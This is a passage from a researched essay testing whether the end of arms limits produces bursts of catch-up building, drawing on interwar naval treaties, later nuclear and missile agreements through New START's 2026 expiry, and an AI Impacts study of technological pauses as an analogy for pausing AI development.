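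These payments preserved a small core of firms, but far too little capacity for rearmament. After 1931 the Admiralty subsidized new plant to make another 18,000 tons of armor a year, but some of it was still not ready at the end of 1937. Britain ordered more than 12,500 tons of armor from Czechoslovakia, of which 10,000 had arrived when war broke out.

By 1939 other shortages had replaced armor as the main cause of delays to armored ships. At the beginning of 1938 gun mountings were already arriving at least three months late, mainly for lack of skilled workers, and the Admiralty had to reschedule its whole building program around them. Shortages of fire control gear, the instruments that aim a ship's guns, caused equally serious delays. In mid-1939 factories were expected to supply only about 35 percent of the main equipment that cruisers and battleships needed for aiming at aircraft, and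 only about 10 percent of some equipment that destroyers needed. The treaties don't explain all of that shortage, because air attack had become a much greater threat since 1918 and the army wanted the same kind of equipment.

Britain did have one literal stockpile, four twin 15-inch gun mountings from the First World War. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, they were in storage at Devonport, left over from two ships that Britain had converted into carriers. Heavy guns took so long to make that they limited how many battleships Britain could add in 1936 and 1937. The navy eventually used the stored mountings for its last battleship, Vanguard, but it did not begin that ship until 1941 and finished it in 1946, after the war.

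The yards were in better shape than the factories. In the early 1920s, Britain had about 200 more slipways than in 1913, far more than it could fill. The number of berths fell in the early 1930s and some equipment became badly out of date, but *Early Replacement* concludes that the real shortage was labor. The shipbuilding workforce grew from about 100,000 in 1935 to 140,000 in 1939, still too few for both merchant ships and the navy.

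It is harder to say how much of the decline the treaties caused. Naval spending had already fallen by almost half, from £156.5 million in 1919–20 to £80.8 million in 1921–22, as Britain recovered from the war. It fell another 30 percent the next year, the first full year under the treaty. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* describes arms makers that lost customers at home and overseas while also suffering from a slump in steel. Some of these firms would probably have failed even without a treaty.

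Government planning also played a part. During the First World War, ordinary factories learned to mass-produce weapons. *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments* argues that this experience made specialist firms seem less important to planners, and that this belief mattered more than disarmament did. The lesson was reasonable for shells, but much less so for battleship turrets. Miller instead blames the Cabinet, which received sound advice about the bottlenecks but did not act on it early enough.

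Money remained tight even after the danger was obvious. *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (Tinline, 2026) explains that ministers feared rapid rearmament would damage the economy. The Admiralty wanted 20 capital ships by 1942, but the Cabinet would pay only for a program based on 15. At the turn of 1938 the Treasury rejected a larger program, partly because industry could not have built it. By then the shortages of money and capacity were reinforcing each other, since firms would not invest in new plant without the promise of long-term orders.

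### Whether the treaties held the United States back

A limit can cause unused capability to build up only if it stops something that would otherwise have happened. The treaties did stop the United States from building battleships, but Congress and the White House kept construction of nearly every other kind of American warship below what the treaties allowed.

The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers. In the 1920s Congress authorized eight of the large cruisers the admirals wanted, but at first paid for only two. The London treaty of 1930 then limited the total for each type of ship, and the navy was well below those limits. *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* (Andrade, 1966) describes a bill, introduced that May, to build up to the new limits by 1936. Congress did not act on the bill, which called for about 240,000 tons of cruisers, destroyers,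 submarines and carriers, at a cost of more than $500 million. Carriers made up 69,000 tons of this, about half the American allowance for carriers.

The navy's planners tried again in October 1930 with a five-year program, and asked again in 1931 when the first requests failed. President Herbert Hoover opposed any expansion and allowed little more than token replacement of old ships. On September 12, 1931, six days before Japan invaded Manchuria, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee told reporters after talking with Hoover that "no wars are in sight".

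Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London in 1930, later denied that the treaty had stopped the United States from building, and in his memoirs he blamed "Congress and the President, supported by the public". He had a reason to defend a treaty he had negotiated, but he was also blaming Hoover, in whose Cabinet he had served. The building plans support him. Michael Krepon notes in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) that even in 1936, American plans did not aim to reach treaty strength until 1942.

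The historian Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a widely read history of the navy in World War II, took the opposite view. He thought the treaties had left Guam and the Philippines defenseless, and that the navy would have been better prepared if the United States had never signed one. Andrade rejects both claims. He doubts Congress would have paid to finish the big building program of 1916, and thinks that without a treaty Japan would probably have had more than three battleships for every five American ones. He is also certain that Congress would not have paid for the bases the navy wanted.

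Andrade seems too sure about the bases. Congress was willing to spend heavily on ships from 1934, and the ban on new fortifications lasted through 1936, so the treaty may have prevented two or three years of work on them. He is more persuasive about the ships, since Congress had refused to pay for thousands of tons of ships that the treaty allowed.

Critics can still argue, with some evidence, that the treaties made Americans feel safe and so weakened support for building warships. Hoover saw the London treaty as a step toward complete disarmament and did not want new American ships to revive the tensions he thought it had eased. But the country was also in a depression, and both parties wanted to cut spending, so nobody can say how much Hoover would have resisted new ships without the treaty.

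The underbuilding matters for the overhang argument, whatever its cause, because a navy that starts to fill a long-unused treaty allowance grows quickly, and that growth can be mistaken for the release of capability that a treaty had held back. Much of the American building that began in 1933 filled unused allowance while the limits were still in force.

### Why Japan left

Japanese admirals fought over the treaties from the beginning. In 1922 Japan accepted a battleship fleet 60 percent as large as America's. In return its chief negotiator, Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, obtained the ban on new Pacific fortifications, which would weaken any American fleet that tried to cross the ocean. Vice Admiral Kanji Kato thought Japan needed at least 70 percent. When Japan accepted less, he swore that war with America had begun, and after Tomosaburo Kato died in 1923 he gathered a faction to fight the treaty.

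The London treaty of 1930 made the dispute much worse. It allowed Japan nearly 70 percent of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers, the type that admirals on both sides valued most. To soften this, the Americans agreed to finish their last heavy cruisers late, so that Japan's ratio in that class would reach about 72 percent in 1935 and then decline. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi argued that refusing would start an arms race Japan could not win, and he needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died after months of illness. Kanji Kato and his allies gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential positions in the navy.

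The Japanese navy's position was therefore about to get worse when it demanded new terms in 1934, and American building made the problem more urgent. Japan's real share was higher than the treaty ratio as long as Congress left the American allowance unfilled. In January 1936 a Japanese spokesman quoted in Papers Past's *Naval Policy* denied that Japan wanted a building race but admitted that American building up to the treaty limits was causing uneasiness.

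Japan asked for a "common upper limit", meaning the same maximum for all three navies. The United States and Britain refused. The US Naval Institute partly blames both countries because neither Roosevelt nor the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, put his prestige behind the talks. By then governments also treated fleet ratios as a measure of national status, which made it harder to compromise on the numbers.

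Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, thinks the navy acted rationally in opposing limits that it believed endangered the country. In his view the failure lay with the government, where weaknesses dating from the nineteenth century kept civilian leaders from overruling the navy and putting diplomacy first. Diplomats and generals warned against provoking an arms race, but the country had just come through an attempted military coup, and nobody in Tokyo dared to confront the admirals.

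*Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) argues that the system was vulnerable because it left out some countries and some kinds of weapon. That explains why Britain and France were already worried about German and Italian ships, but the fight over ratios better explains Japan's decision.

All of these explanations attribute Japan's departure to strategy, status and domestic politics, and none depends on unused designs or idle shipyards having tempted Japan to leave.

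### What industrial records add to ship counts

When British yards laid the warship keels of 1937, factories did not yet have the capacity to make the gun mountings and fire control gear those ships would need. A yard can lay a keel years before it needs the guns, though a battleship's last turret had to be in place about twelve months before the ship was finished. Factory records therefore give a different picture of naval rearmament from keel dates, which suggest that it was fastest in 1937. The Admiralty had four suppliers of fire control gear in 1936 and 28 in 1939, with nine times the capacity. Most of the inputs that finished the 1937 ships came from this expansion rather than from what was left over from the treaty years.

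Spending figures help with the question of cause, because they cover weapons that no naval treaty had limited.

| British spending on equipment and stores (£ millions) | Year to March 1934 | Year to March 1939 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 20.9 | 82.9 | 4 times |
| Army | 6.9 | 67.6 | 10 times |
| Air force | 9.4 | 109.9 | 12 times |

The navy's budget rose least, partly because it started from a higher level than the other two services' budgets and the navy had less to replace. But if the end of the naval limits had been the main cause of British rearmament, the navy's budget should have risen most. The table is more consistent with Britain arming against Germany in every way it could afford, and fearing bombers most.

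Spending is an imperfect measure of output, however. Labor and materials for warships cost about 20 percent more in 1938 than in 1935. Prices were also inflated because thirteen shipbuilders had formed a secret group in the 1920s that fixed bids for navy contracts. Miller found that it grew into a sophisticated profiteering scheme, which the Admiralty did not shut down until 1941. He pieced parts of this history together from several firms' papers because many company files are damaged or incomplete.

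## Other limits that ended, with and without a burst

The eight other limits below ended between 1987 and 2026 in one of four ways: a deal between rivals broke down, a country withdrew from a treaty, a country dropped a promise it had made on its own, or a treaty expired. Some of these endings led to a burst of weapons building and others to very little. The first two years after each limit ended matter most, because other causes increasingly affect what happens later.

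### North Korea's sealed fuel rods

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. It had just unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for several bombs, but North Korea would first have to separate it chemically, a step called reprocessing. For eight years the rods stayed in sealed cans in a pond near the reactor, while international inspectors monitored them.

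The deal broke down at the end of 2002. American officials accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb, and the oil deliveries stopped. In December North Korea broke the seals and sent the inspectors home. By its own account, it had reprocessed all the rods by the end of June 2003. Outside experts estimate that this produced 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four to six bombs. Before the freeze it had separated perhaps ten kilograms at most.

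This was a burst, and it clearly drew on stored plutonium, which the reactor had made before the freeze began. The remaining work took only half a year.

North Korea did not catch up, however. Without the freeze, it could have reprocessed the same rods in 1994 and kept running the reactor, which makes about six kilograms of plutonium a year. It lost eight years of that output, or nearly 50 kilograms. It lost far more from two larger reactors that were under construction in 1994 and could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. They decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never finished them.

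The cause is harder to judge. North Korea could not reprocess the rods while the seals held, so the freeze had to end first. But President George W. Bush had named the country part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002, and the United States invaded Iraq less than three months after the inspectors left Yongbyon. A government that feared it might be next had a strong reason to want bombs, whatever happened to the freeze. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

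### North Korea's missile halt

In April 2018 Kim Jong Un announced that North Korea would stop testing nuclear bombs and intercontinental missiles. It had tested three such missiles in 2017, its first year of testing them. Talks with the United States failed in early 2019, and at the start of 2020 Kim said he no longer felt bound by his promise. He still waited more than two years, until March 2022, to fly another intercontinental missile over its full course.

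North Korea's halt covered only tests of its longest-range missiles, so its engineers kept designing new ones. It resumed testing short-range missiles in May 2019. In October 2020, more than a year before long-range testing resumed, the army paraded one of the designs it later tested, the Hwasong-17, a very large intercontinental missile that had not yet flown. North Korea tested about eight intercontinental missiles in 2022 and five in 2023, by the usual counts, which include failures and partial tests.

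Whether this was catch-up depends on the baseline. North Korea tested about 13 of these missiles from 2018 through 2023. That is fewer than the 18 it would have tested at its 2017 rate, but more than the nine it would have tested at its average rate for 2016 and 2017.

Kim's promise also covered nuclear tests, but North Korea conducted none in 2022 or 2023, even during the burst of missile tests. By 2017 North Korea had tested six nuclear bombs, the last very powerful, while its long-range missiles were new and largely unproven. In January 2021 Kim published a list of the weapons he wanted, and the missile tests followed it fairly closely. His plans seem to explain the burst better than the end of the halt does.

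### Iran's enrichment after 2018

The 2015 deal between Iran and six other countries limited how much uranium Iran could enrich, and to what level. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that splits most easily, and a bomb usually needs about 90 percent. Officials judged the deal by breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon if it stopped complying. Building the weapon would take longer.

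Breakout time is roughly the enrichment work remaining divided by the work a country's centrifuges can do each year. Starting from natural uranium, one bomb takes about 5,000 standard units of work. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, each of which does a little under one unit a year, so breakout would take about a year. Starting with partly enriched uranium shortens the time sharply, because most of the work comes at the beginning. Enriching to 4.5 percent takes about two-thirds of the work, to 20 percent about nine-tenths, and to 60 percent about 97 percent. The deal therefore capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stock at 300 kilograms.

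The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them one at a time.

| Date | Situation | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | Before the first limits | 2 to 3 months |
| January 2016 | Limits take effect | About 12 months |
| May 2018 | United States leaves the deal | About 12 months |
| May 2020 | Stock about eight times the cap, enriched to 4.5 percent | 3 to 4 months |
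| Early 2023 | Large stocks at 20 and 60 percent | About 12 days |

Two years after the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal, Iran was still a little further from a bomb than it had been in 2013. The burst came after it began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April.

Iran relied less on stored inputs than North Korea did, because it had shipped about 11 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015 and needed time to make a new stock. But it had kept thousands of dismantled centrifuges in storage, including about 1,000 of a more advanced type that it began reinstalling in 2020. The deal also let it continue some research on newer centrifuges.

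Iran announced most of its early steps in advance and offered to reverse them in return for sanctions relief, so they look more like bargaining than a rush to build a bomb. The two big jumps in enrichment followed attacks. Days after a leading nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, was killed in November 2020, parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent. The move to 60 percent came days after sabotage at the Natanz enrichment plant. The end of the deal made both steps possible, but the attacks probably explain their timing. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, so later figures are of little use for judging the effect of leaving the deal.

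### A missile test sixteen days after a treaty

The INF treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and on August 2, 2019, the United States left the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the U.S. executive branch withdraws from such agreements when it judges that they no longer serve national security.

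On August 18, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk cruise missile from a launcher on land, and it flew more than 500 kilometers. Engineers could do this so quickly because the navy had used the Tomahawk for decades. The treaty banned launching such missiles from the ground but not from ships, so work on the missile itself, the hard part, had never stopped. Congress had also begun to fund research on a ground-launched missile while the treaty was still in force.

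Little followed the test, although it looked like a sudden release of stored capability. The United States tested a ballistic missile in December 2019 but had not deployed a ground-launched missile of this kind two years after the treaty ended. The army received its first Tomahawk launchers in late 2022. This was not a burst by the standard of the 1980s, when the United States deployed hundreds of missiles of the banned type.

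The evidence suggests that Russia broke the treaty by building the 9M729 missile before the treaty ended in August 2019, so any count of missiles after that date would include some that Russia had already built. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that debris in Ukraine has confirmed Russia's use of the missile.

### The Soviet and French test halts

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing again on August 6, 1985, this time alone. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, first promised to stop until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. The United States kept testing, but he extended the halt several times. On February 5, 1987, his government announced that the halt was over, and it resumed testing on February 26.

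The table uses the common tally of Soviet tests, not the official list. It separates explosions for weapons work from peaceful ones, which the Soviet Union used for jobs such as digging and probing the earth's crust.

| Year | All tests | Peaceful explosions | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 27 | 10 | 17 |
| 1984 | 29 | 11 | 18 |
| 1985 (halt from August 6) | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 1986 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
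| 1987 (from February 26) | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| 1988 | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| 1989 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The Soviet Union averaged 2.3 tests a month in the two years before 1985, and 2.4 a month from its return to testing until the end of 1987. Excluding peaceful explosions, the rate rose from about 1.5 a month to 1.8, which might be a very small burst, but the average for 1987 and 1988 together was back at about 1.5. At the old rate, the Soviet Union would have held about 43 tests during the halt, and it did not make up any of them later.

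The quick restart shows that the test sites had stayed ready, so lack of readiness can't explain why there was no burst. A better explanation is that Gorbachev wanted a test ban. In November 1987 his diplomats began new talks on limiting tests, and the next year American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's sites. In 1989 public protest in Kazakhstan helped force the cancellation of many tests, which explains much of the drop that year but not the ordinary pace of testing in 1987.

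France stopped nuclear testing in April 1992 and resumed in September 1995. President Jacques Chirac had announced a final series of up to eight tests, to approve a new submarine warhead and to collect data for computer simulations that would replace testing. France held six tests in less than five months, then stopped permanently. In 1996 it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, and it also dismantled its test site in the Pacific.

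France's 1995 series was slower than the one before the halt. It had six tests in under five months, while the six tests of 1991 took about ten weeks. Its annual rate is more than twice that of 1991 only if the 1991 tests are averaged over the whole year. In the two years after testing resumed, France held half as many tests as in 1990 and 1991. The series did draw on some stored work, since designers had nearly finished the new warhead before the halt ended. It was short because France wanted the data in order to stop testing, and protests around the world may have shortened it a little more.

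### Missile defenses after 2002

The ABM treaty of 1972 restricted defenses against long-range missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, it reduced the incentive for a race between offensive missiles and defenses. A 1974 amendment limited each country to 100 interceptors at a single site. The United States withdrew from the treaty on June 13, 2002.

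Workers broke ground on new silos in Alaska two days later, but the first interceptor did not go into its silo until July 2004. The country had fewer than ten interceptors by the end of that year and 44 by 2017. That was less than half the number the treaty had allowed, although some were at a second site and all were part of a nationwide defense, which the treaty had banned.

The missile defense budget rose before the withdrawal, from about $4.8 billion in 2001 to $7.8 billion in 2002, then stayed roughly level for two years. The treaty's end removed a legal barrier, but the technology was the bigger obstacle. Hitting a warhead in space is very difficult, several tests had failed, and engineers were still struggling to make the program work.

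Russia reacted more slowly. Kristensen and colleagues think it is modernizing its nuclear forces partly because its leaders believe American defenses could one day weaken its ability to retaliate. Missiles built to counter those defenses took well over a decade to appear, and some are not ready yet. Looking only at the two years after the treaty ended, or only at defensive weapons, would miss this reaction.

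### Ten months without New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, which are long-range nuclear weapons ready for use. It expired on February 5, 2026, a date both countries had known for five years. Neither country chose the date to suit a crisis, so there is less doubt about causes here than in the other cases.

The two countries also have unusually large stored inputs. The United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). It keeps them as insurance against technical failures or new threats, so they are a form of readiness. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates how many warheads each country could add to its forces, and the two reports by Kristensen and colleagues help show how quickly they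 could do so.

| Weapons | What the United States could add | What Russia could add | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Hundreds, from a total of up to 800 | Hundreds | Hours to weeks |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | Months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Up to several years |

If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double. In January, Knox (2026) warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that they could add hundreds of weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The Federation of American Scientists considers a maximum increase very unlikely. Submarines must return to port for loading, and planners don't want every missile to carry its maximum, because a crew could then launch only large numbers of warheads at once.

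Ten months later, there is no public evidence that either country has begun such an increase. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired. The United States never formally accepted, and an American official later rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal." In February 2026, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did, and he expected it to do so for the foreseeable future (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

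The United States has prepared to do more. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the air force says it could, if ordered, put extra warheads on its land-based missiles and make all 76 of its B-52 bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. It had converted 30 of the bombers to carry only conventional weapons under New START, and Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*, expected it could reverse this fairly quickly. Congress has provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy closed under the treaty. On March 3 the air force test-fired a land-based missile with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, according to Air Force Materiel Command. The launch was not a new step, because the air force had held similar tests while the treaty was in force.

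In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, complained about these preparations but acknowledged that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*). Two months later the Kremlin said talks on a replacement treaty should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

On November 19 Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks. They set no limits on weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They also gave no timetable for the talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

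Two recent changes could be mistaken for a burst of weapons building. Kristensen and colleagues raised their estimate of Russia's stockpile slightly in 2026, to about 4,400 warheads, but mainly because the American military had published its own figure. In May, Russia made the first successful flight of its Sarmat missile since 2022, but New START had never banned that missile, which was supposed to enter service in 2018.

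China's arsenal, which no treaty has ever limited, is growing fastest. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)). China's buildup began years before New START expired, so the end of the treaty can't have caused it. If the United States adds warheads in 2027 because of China, the increase will come after the end of New START but won't simply be a result of it.

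The evidence so far is weak. Ten months is too short for most of the work on land-based missiles, and Putin's offer covers only one year. Outsiders can also see less since Russia stopped sharing data in 2023, and American officials thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. A few dozen extra warheads on either side could easily go unnoticed. Loading hundreds of bombs onto aircraft is the fastest option and would be harder to hide, so the lack of any sign of it is some evidence against an immediate rush.

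### The call to resume nuclear testing

The American halt on nuclear explosions has lasted since September 1992, and no country except North Korea has openly held a nuclear test since the 1990s. At the end of October 2025, Trump ordered the Department of War (his administration's name for the Defense Department) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy runs nuclear tests, not the Department of War. The order might also have meant missile test flights, which had never stopped. Within days the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

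By early December 2026 the order had not led to any announced American nuclear explosion. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, set off ordinary chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting other countries' small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

The order did affect Russia. After Trump's announcement, Russia's defense minister recommended starting preparations for full-scale tests at once, though Russia had earlier promised not to test unless the United States did. The head of Russia's Arctic test site had said in 2024 that the site was fully ready. Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. The United States has held more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so China would probably learn more from a return to testing than the United States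 would.

In February 2026 American officials accused China of having held very small nuclear tests, muffled to weaken the seismic signal. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials have since discussed the accusation quietly, and that Washington has been pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. The American halt to testing has not ended, so it isn't one of the eight cases here, but it shows how suspicion could end a halt, with each government preparing to test because it thinks the other might.

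### What separates the two groups

Stored material mattered most when it needed little further work. North Korea took half a year to turn its sealed rods into plutonium for bombs. Iran had sent its uranium abroad and needed more than two years to get closer to a bomb than it had been before the limits. Stored inputs make a burst possible and fast, but a government still has to want one. Large stores have not led to a rush since New START expired, and the United States carried out only two tests in 2019 even though it had a finished missile.

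An immediate threat fits the pattern better. North Korea and Iran faced a much stronger enemy and lacked a weapon, or a bargaining chip, that they badly wanted. France, the United States and the Soviet Union of 1987 already had large or well-tested arsenals and had less to gain from rushing. The Soviet Union of 1961 was behind in missiles and in the middle of the Berlin crisis, so it looks more like North Korea and Iran. But a threat alone is not enough. Russia has been fighting a major war since 2022 and still has not openly abandoned the New START limits.

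Domestic pressure slowed some nuclear programs and advanced others. Protests helped reduce Soviet testing in 1989, while Iran's parliament forced its government to enrich uranium further. North Korea's leaders faced no public pressure to hold back.

Whether one country or both had stopped does not distinguish the limits that ended in a burst from those that didn't. The Soviet halt of 1985 and North Korea's missile halt were both one-sided, but only North Korea's ended in a burst. Mutual restraint may still help explain the lack of a burst since February 2026, because Russia has tied its promise to American behavior and each country knows the other could respond quickly.

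Eight cases can't prove any of this. Three led to a burst, counting Iran's late one. Even if the eight were a random sample of all limits that have ended, the true share that end in a burst could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 76 percent. The sample isn't random, and the cases aren't independent, since North Korea appears twice and the United States was a party to five of the agreements. The explanation based on threat and unmet wants came from these same cases, so only other cases can test it.

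The table applies the four tests to what happened within about two years, except where it gives a later date.

| Limit and end date | What followed | Burst? | Catch-up? | Did stored inputs feed it? | Did the limit's end cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium freeze, December 2002 | Plutonium for four to six bombs in about six months | Yes | No | Yes | Partly; fear of attack also mattered |
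| North Korea's missile halt, early 2022 | About 13 intercontinental missile tests in two years | Yes | Depends on the baseline | Yes | Probably less than Kim's weapons plan |
| Iran deal, US exit in May 2018 | Breakout time fell from 12 months to 3 or 4 | Not until 2021 | Unclear | Partly | Partly; sanctions and attacks also mattered |
| INF treaty, August 2019 | Two American missile tests, no American deployment | No | No | Yes, for the first test | Yes, for the first test |
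| Soviet test halt, February 1987 | 40 tests by the end of 1988 | No, or very small | No | Unclear | No burst to explain |
| French test halt, September 1995 | Six tests, then a permanent stop | No | No | Partly | No burst to explain |
| ABM treaty, June 2002 | First interceptor in its silo after two years | No | No | Little sign of it | No burst to explain |
| New START, February 2026 | No known increase in ten months | Not so far | Not so far | Large stores, apparently unused | Too early to judge |

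## A search for the same pattern in other technologies

All the cases so far are weapons limits, and the best-known ones are well known because of how they ended. In a study published on December 14, 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts went through several hundred graphs of technological progress, few of them about weapons. He concluded that interruptions do not tend to end in a rush of progress.

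### How the search worked

Heninger looked for technologies that had followed the path in his thought experiment about AI: a clear trend, an outside interruption such as a war or a law, then a fast return to the trend because of better inputs. He left out pauses caused by technical difficulties, because they reveal little about what happens when a government stops a technology and then allows it again. He otherwise defined the pattern loosely, counting lower cost, greater output or better performance as progress.

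Heninger took his graphs from two collections. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a product's average cost and the quantity produced. The other was AI Impacts' own set of 21 case studies, which mostly follow records such as the longest bridge or the fastest aircraft. When a graph had the right shape, he investigated what had caused the pause and the growth after it. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

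AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covered 38 trends, picked because they seemed likely to contain sudden jumps. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. A rush after a pause should have been easier to find among these trends than in an ordinary sample, but Heninger found that jumps were more likely to follow accelerating growth than a pause.

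### The land speed record

The closest match was the land speed record. It climbed steadily between the wars and stopped in 1939. John Cobb next raised it in 1947, reaching 394 mph in a piston-engined car, and his record stood until 1963. Over the next two and a half years, drivers set ten new records, some of them unofficial, mostly as Craig Breedlove and Art Arfons competed with each other. Breedlove set the last of them at 601 mph (Lynceans).

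That is an average gain of about 80 mph a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* gives a sharper change, from 1.8 mph a year to 164. The burst was very large either way, but its exact size depends on where the counting starts.

Heninger's explanation is that the Second World War turned industry to other work while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, but the record did not quite return to its prewar trend, and the rapid gains soon ended. Heninger adds that hardly anyone spent much on the record. If it had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and progress would have been smoother.

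A stored input did feed a burst, but there was no full catch-up. The timing fits the pattern least well. The burst began 18 years after the war ended in 1945, so cheap jet engines set it off, not the return of peace. The war also paid for the jet engine. An interruption that speeds up work on the crucial input is unusually likely to create an overhang, and a ban on AI development would be more likely to slow that work.

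### Other plateaus that spanned the war

A few months before the study, Heninger had compiled a list of plateaus, periods when a technology stopped improving. The list, AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), covers 18 plateaus in 11 data series. The plateaus lasted 21 years on average, and six were under way in 1944.

| Record or measure | Plateau | What followed |
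|---|---|---|
| Land speed | 1939–63 | Jet cars and two years of rapid gains |
| Altitude reached by people | 1935–51 | Rocket aircraft and six records in ten years |
| Brightest artificial light | 1943–60 | Lasers and a ten-billion-fold gain in 16 years |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1943–48 | Progress until 1960, then another plateau |
| Longest bridge span | 1937–82 | Progress resumed |
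| Fuel efficiency of tractors | 1940–70 | No progress by the end of the data |

The altitude record looks very similar to the land speed record, though Heninger's study does not discuss it. AI Impacts suggests that the war drew research away from record flights. Rockets improved greatly in those years, with German V-2s reaching 85 kilometers in 1942 and about 175 in 1944.

Three of the six plateaus ended in a rush, so "No" looks a little too strong. But the altitude plateau began four years before the war, so the war can't have started it. The laser was a new invention, not something engineers had been holding back. None of the six plateaus ended when the war did; the earliest recovery, in power plants, came in 1948.

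### Pauses that nobody imposed

The graph that looked most like an overhang was for optical cables. It shows how much data a cable can carry, multiplied by the distance it can carry that data. Progress stopped in 1985, resumed about five years later and caught up with the old trend, which then continued for at least another decade.

Heninger set this case aside because the pause came from the technology itself. Most generations of the cables needed one important change, but the fourth needed three changes to work together, so it arrived late and brought a bigger improvement. Particle accelerators, the machines physicists use to smash particles together, followed a similar path. The gains from each design shrank until physicists switched to a new one, and progress sped up again.

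One reader objected that these cases are overhangs too, because useful advances accumulate until somebody solves the one problem that keeps them from being used, as centuries of progress in metalworking and physics did before James Watt made the steam engine practical. Many technologies do develop this way, but the comparison doesn't fit a ban well. The cable engineers spent their five-year pause working on the problem that was holding them back, whereas developers who obey a ban stop working on such problems, most of which will still need solving when the ban ends.

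### Bans that ended

Heninger's main example of a full ban followed by a full reversal was Prohibition, which outlawed alcoholic drinks in the United States from 1920 to 1933. American industry became much more efficient in those years, and other countries kept making alcohol, so producers might have been able to make it far more cheaply once it was legal again.

Heninger could not find out whether costs fell sharply after Prohibition. Officials had collected wholesale prices for particular drinks before Prohibition, but later figures give only total spending or total output, so the two can't be compared. He relied instead on estimates by the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel that Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, and took this as a sign that costs had not fallen sharply. This is weak evidence, because Prohibition ended during the Depression, when people had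 less money. Brewing and distilling were also very old industries, so thirteen years of ordinary progress might not have lowered costs enough to notice.

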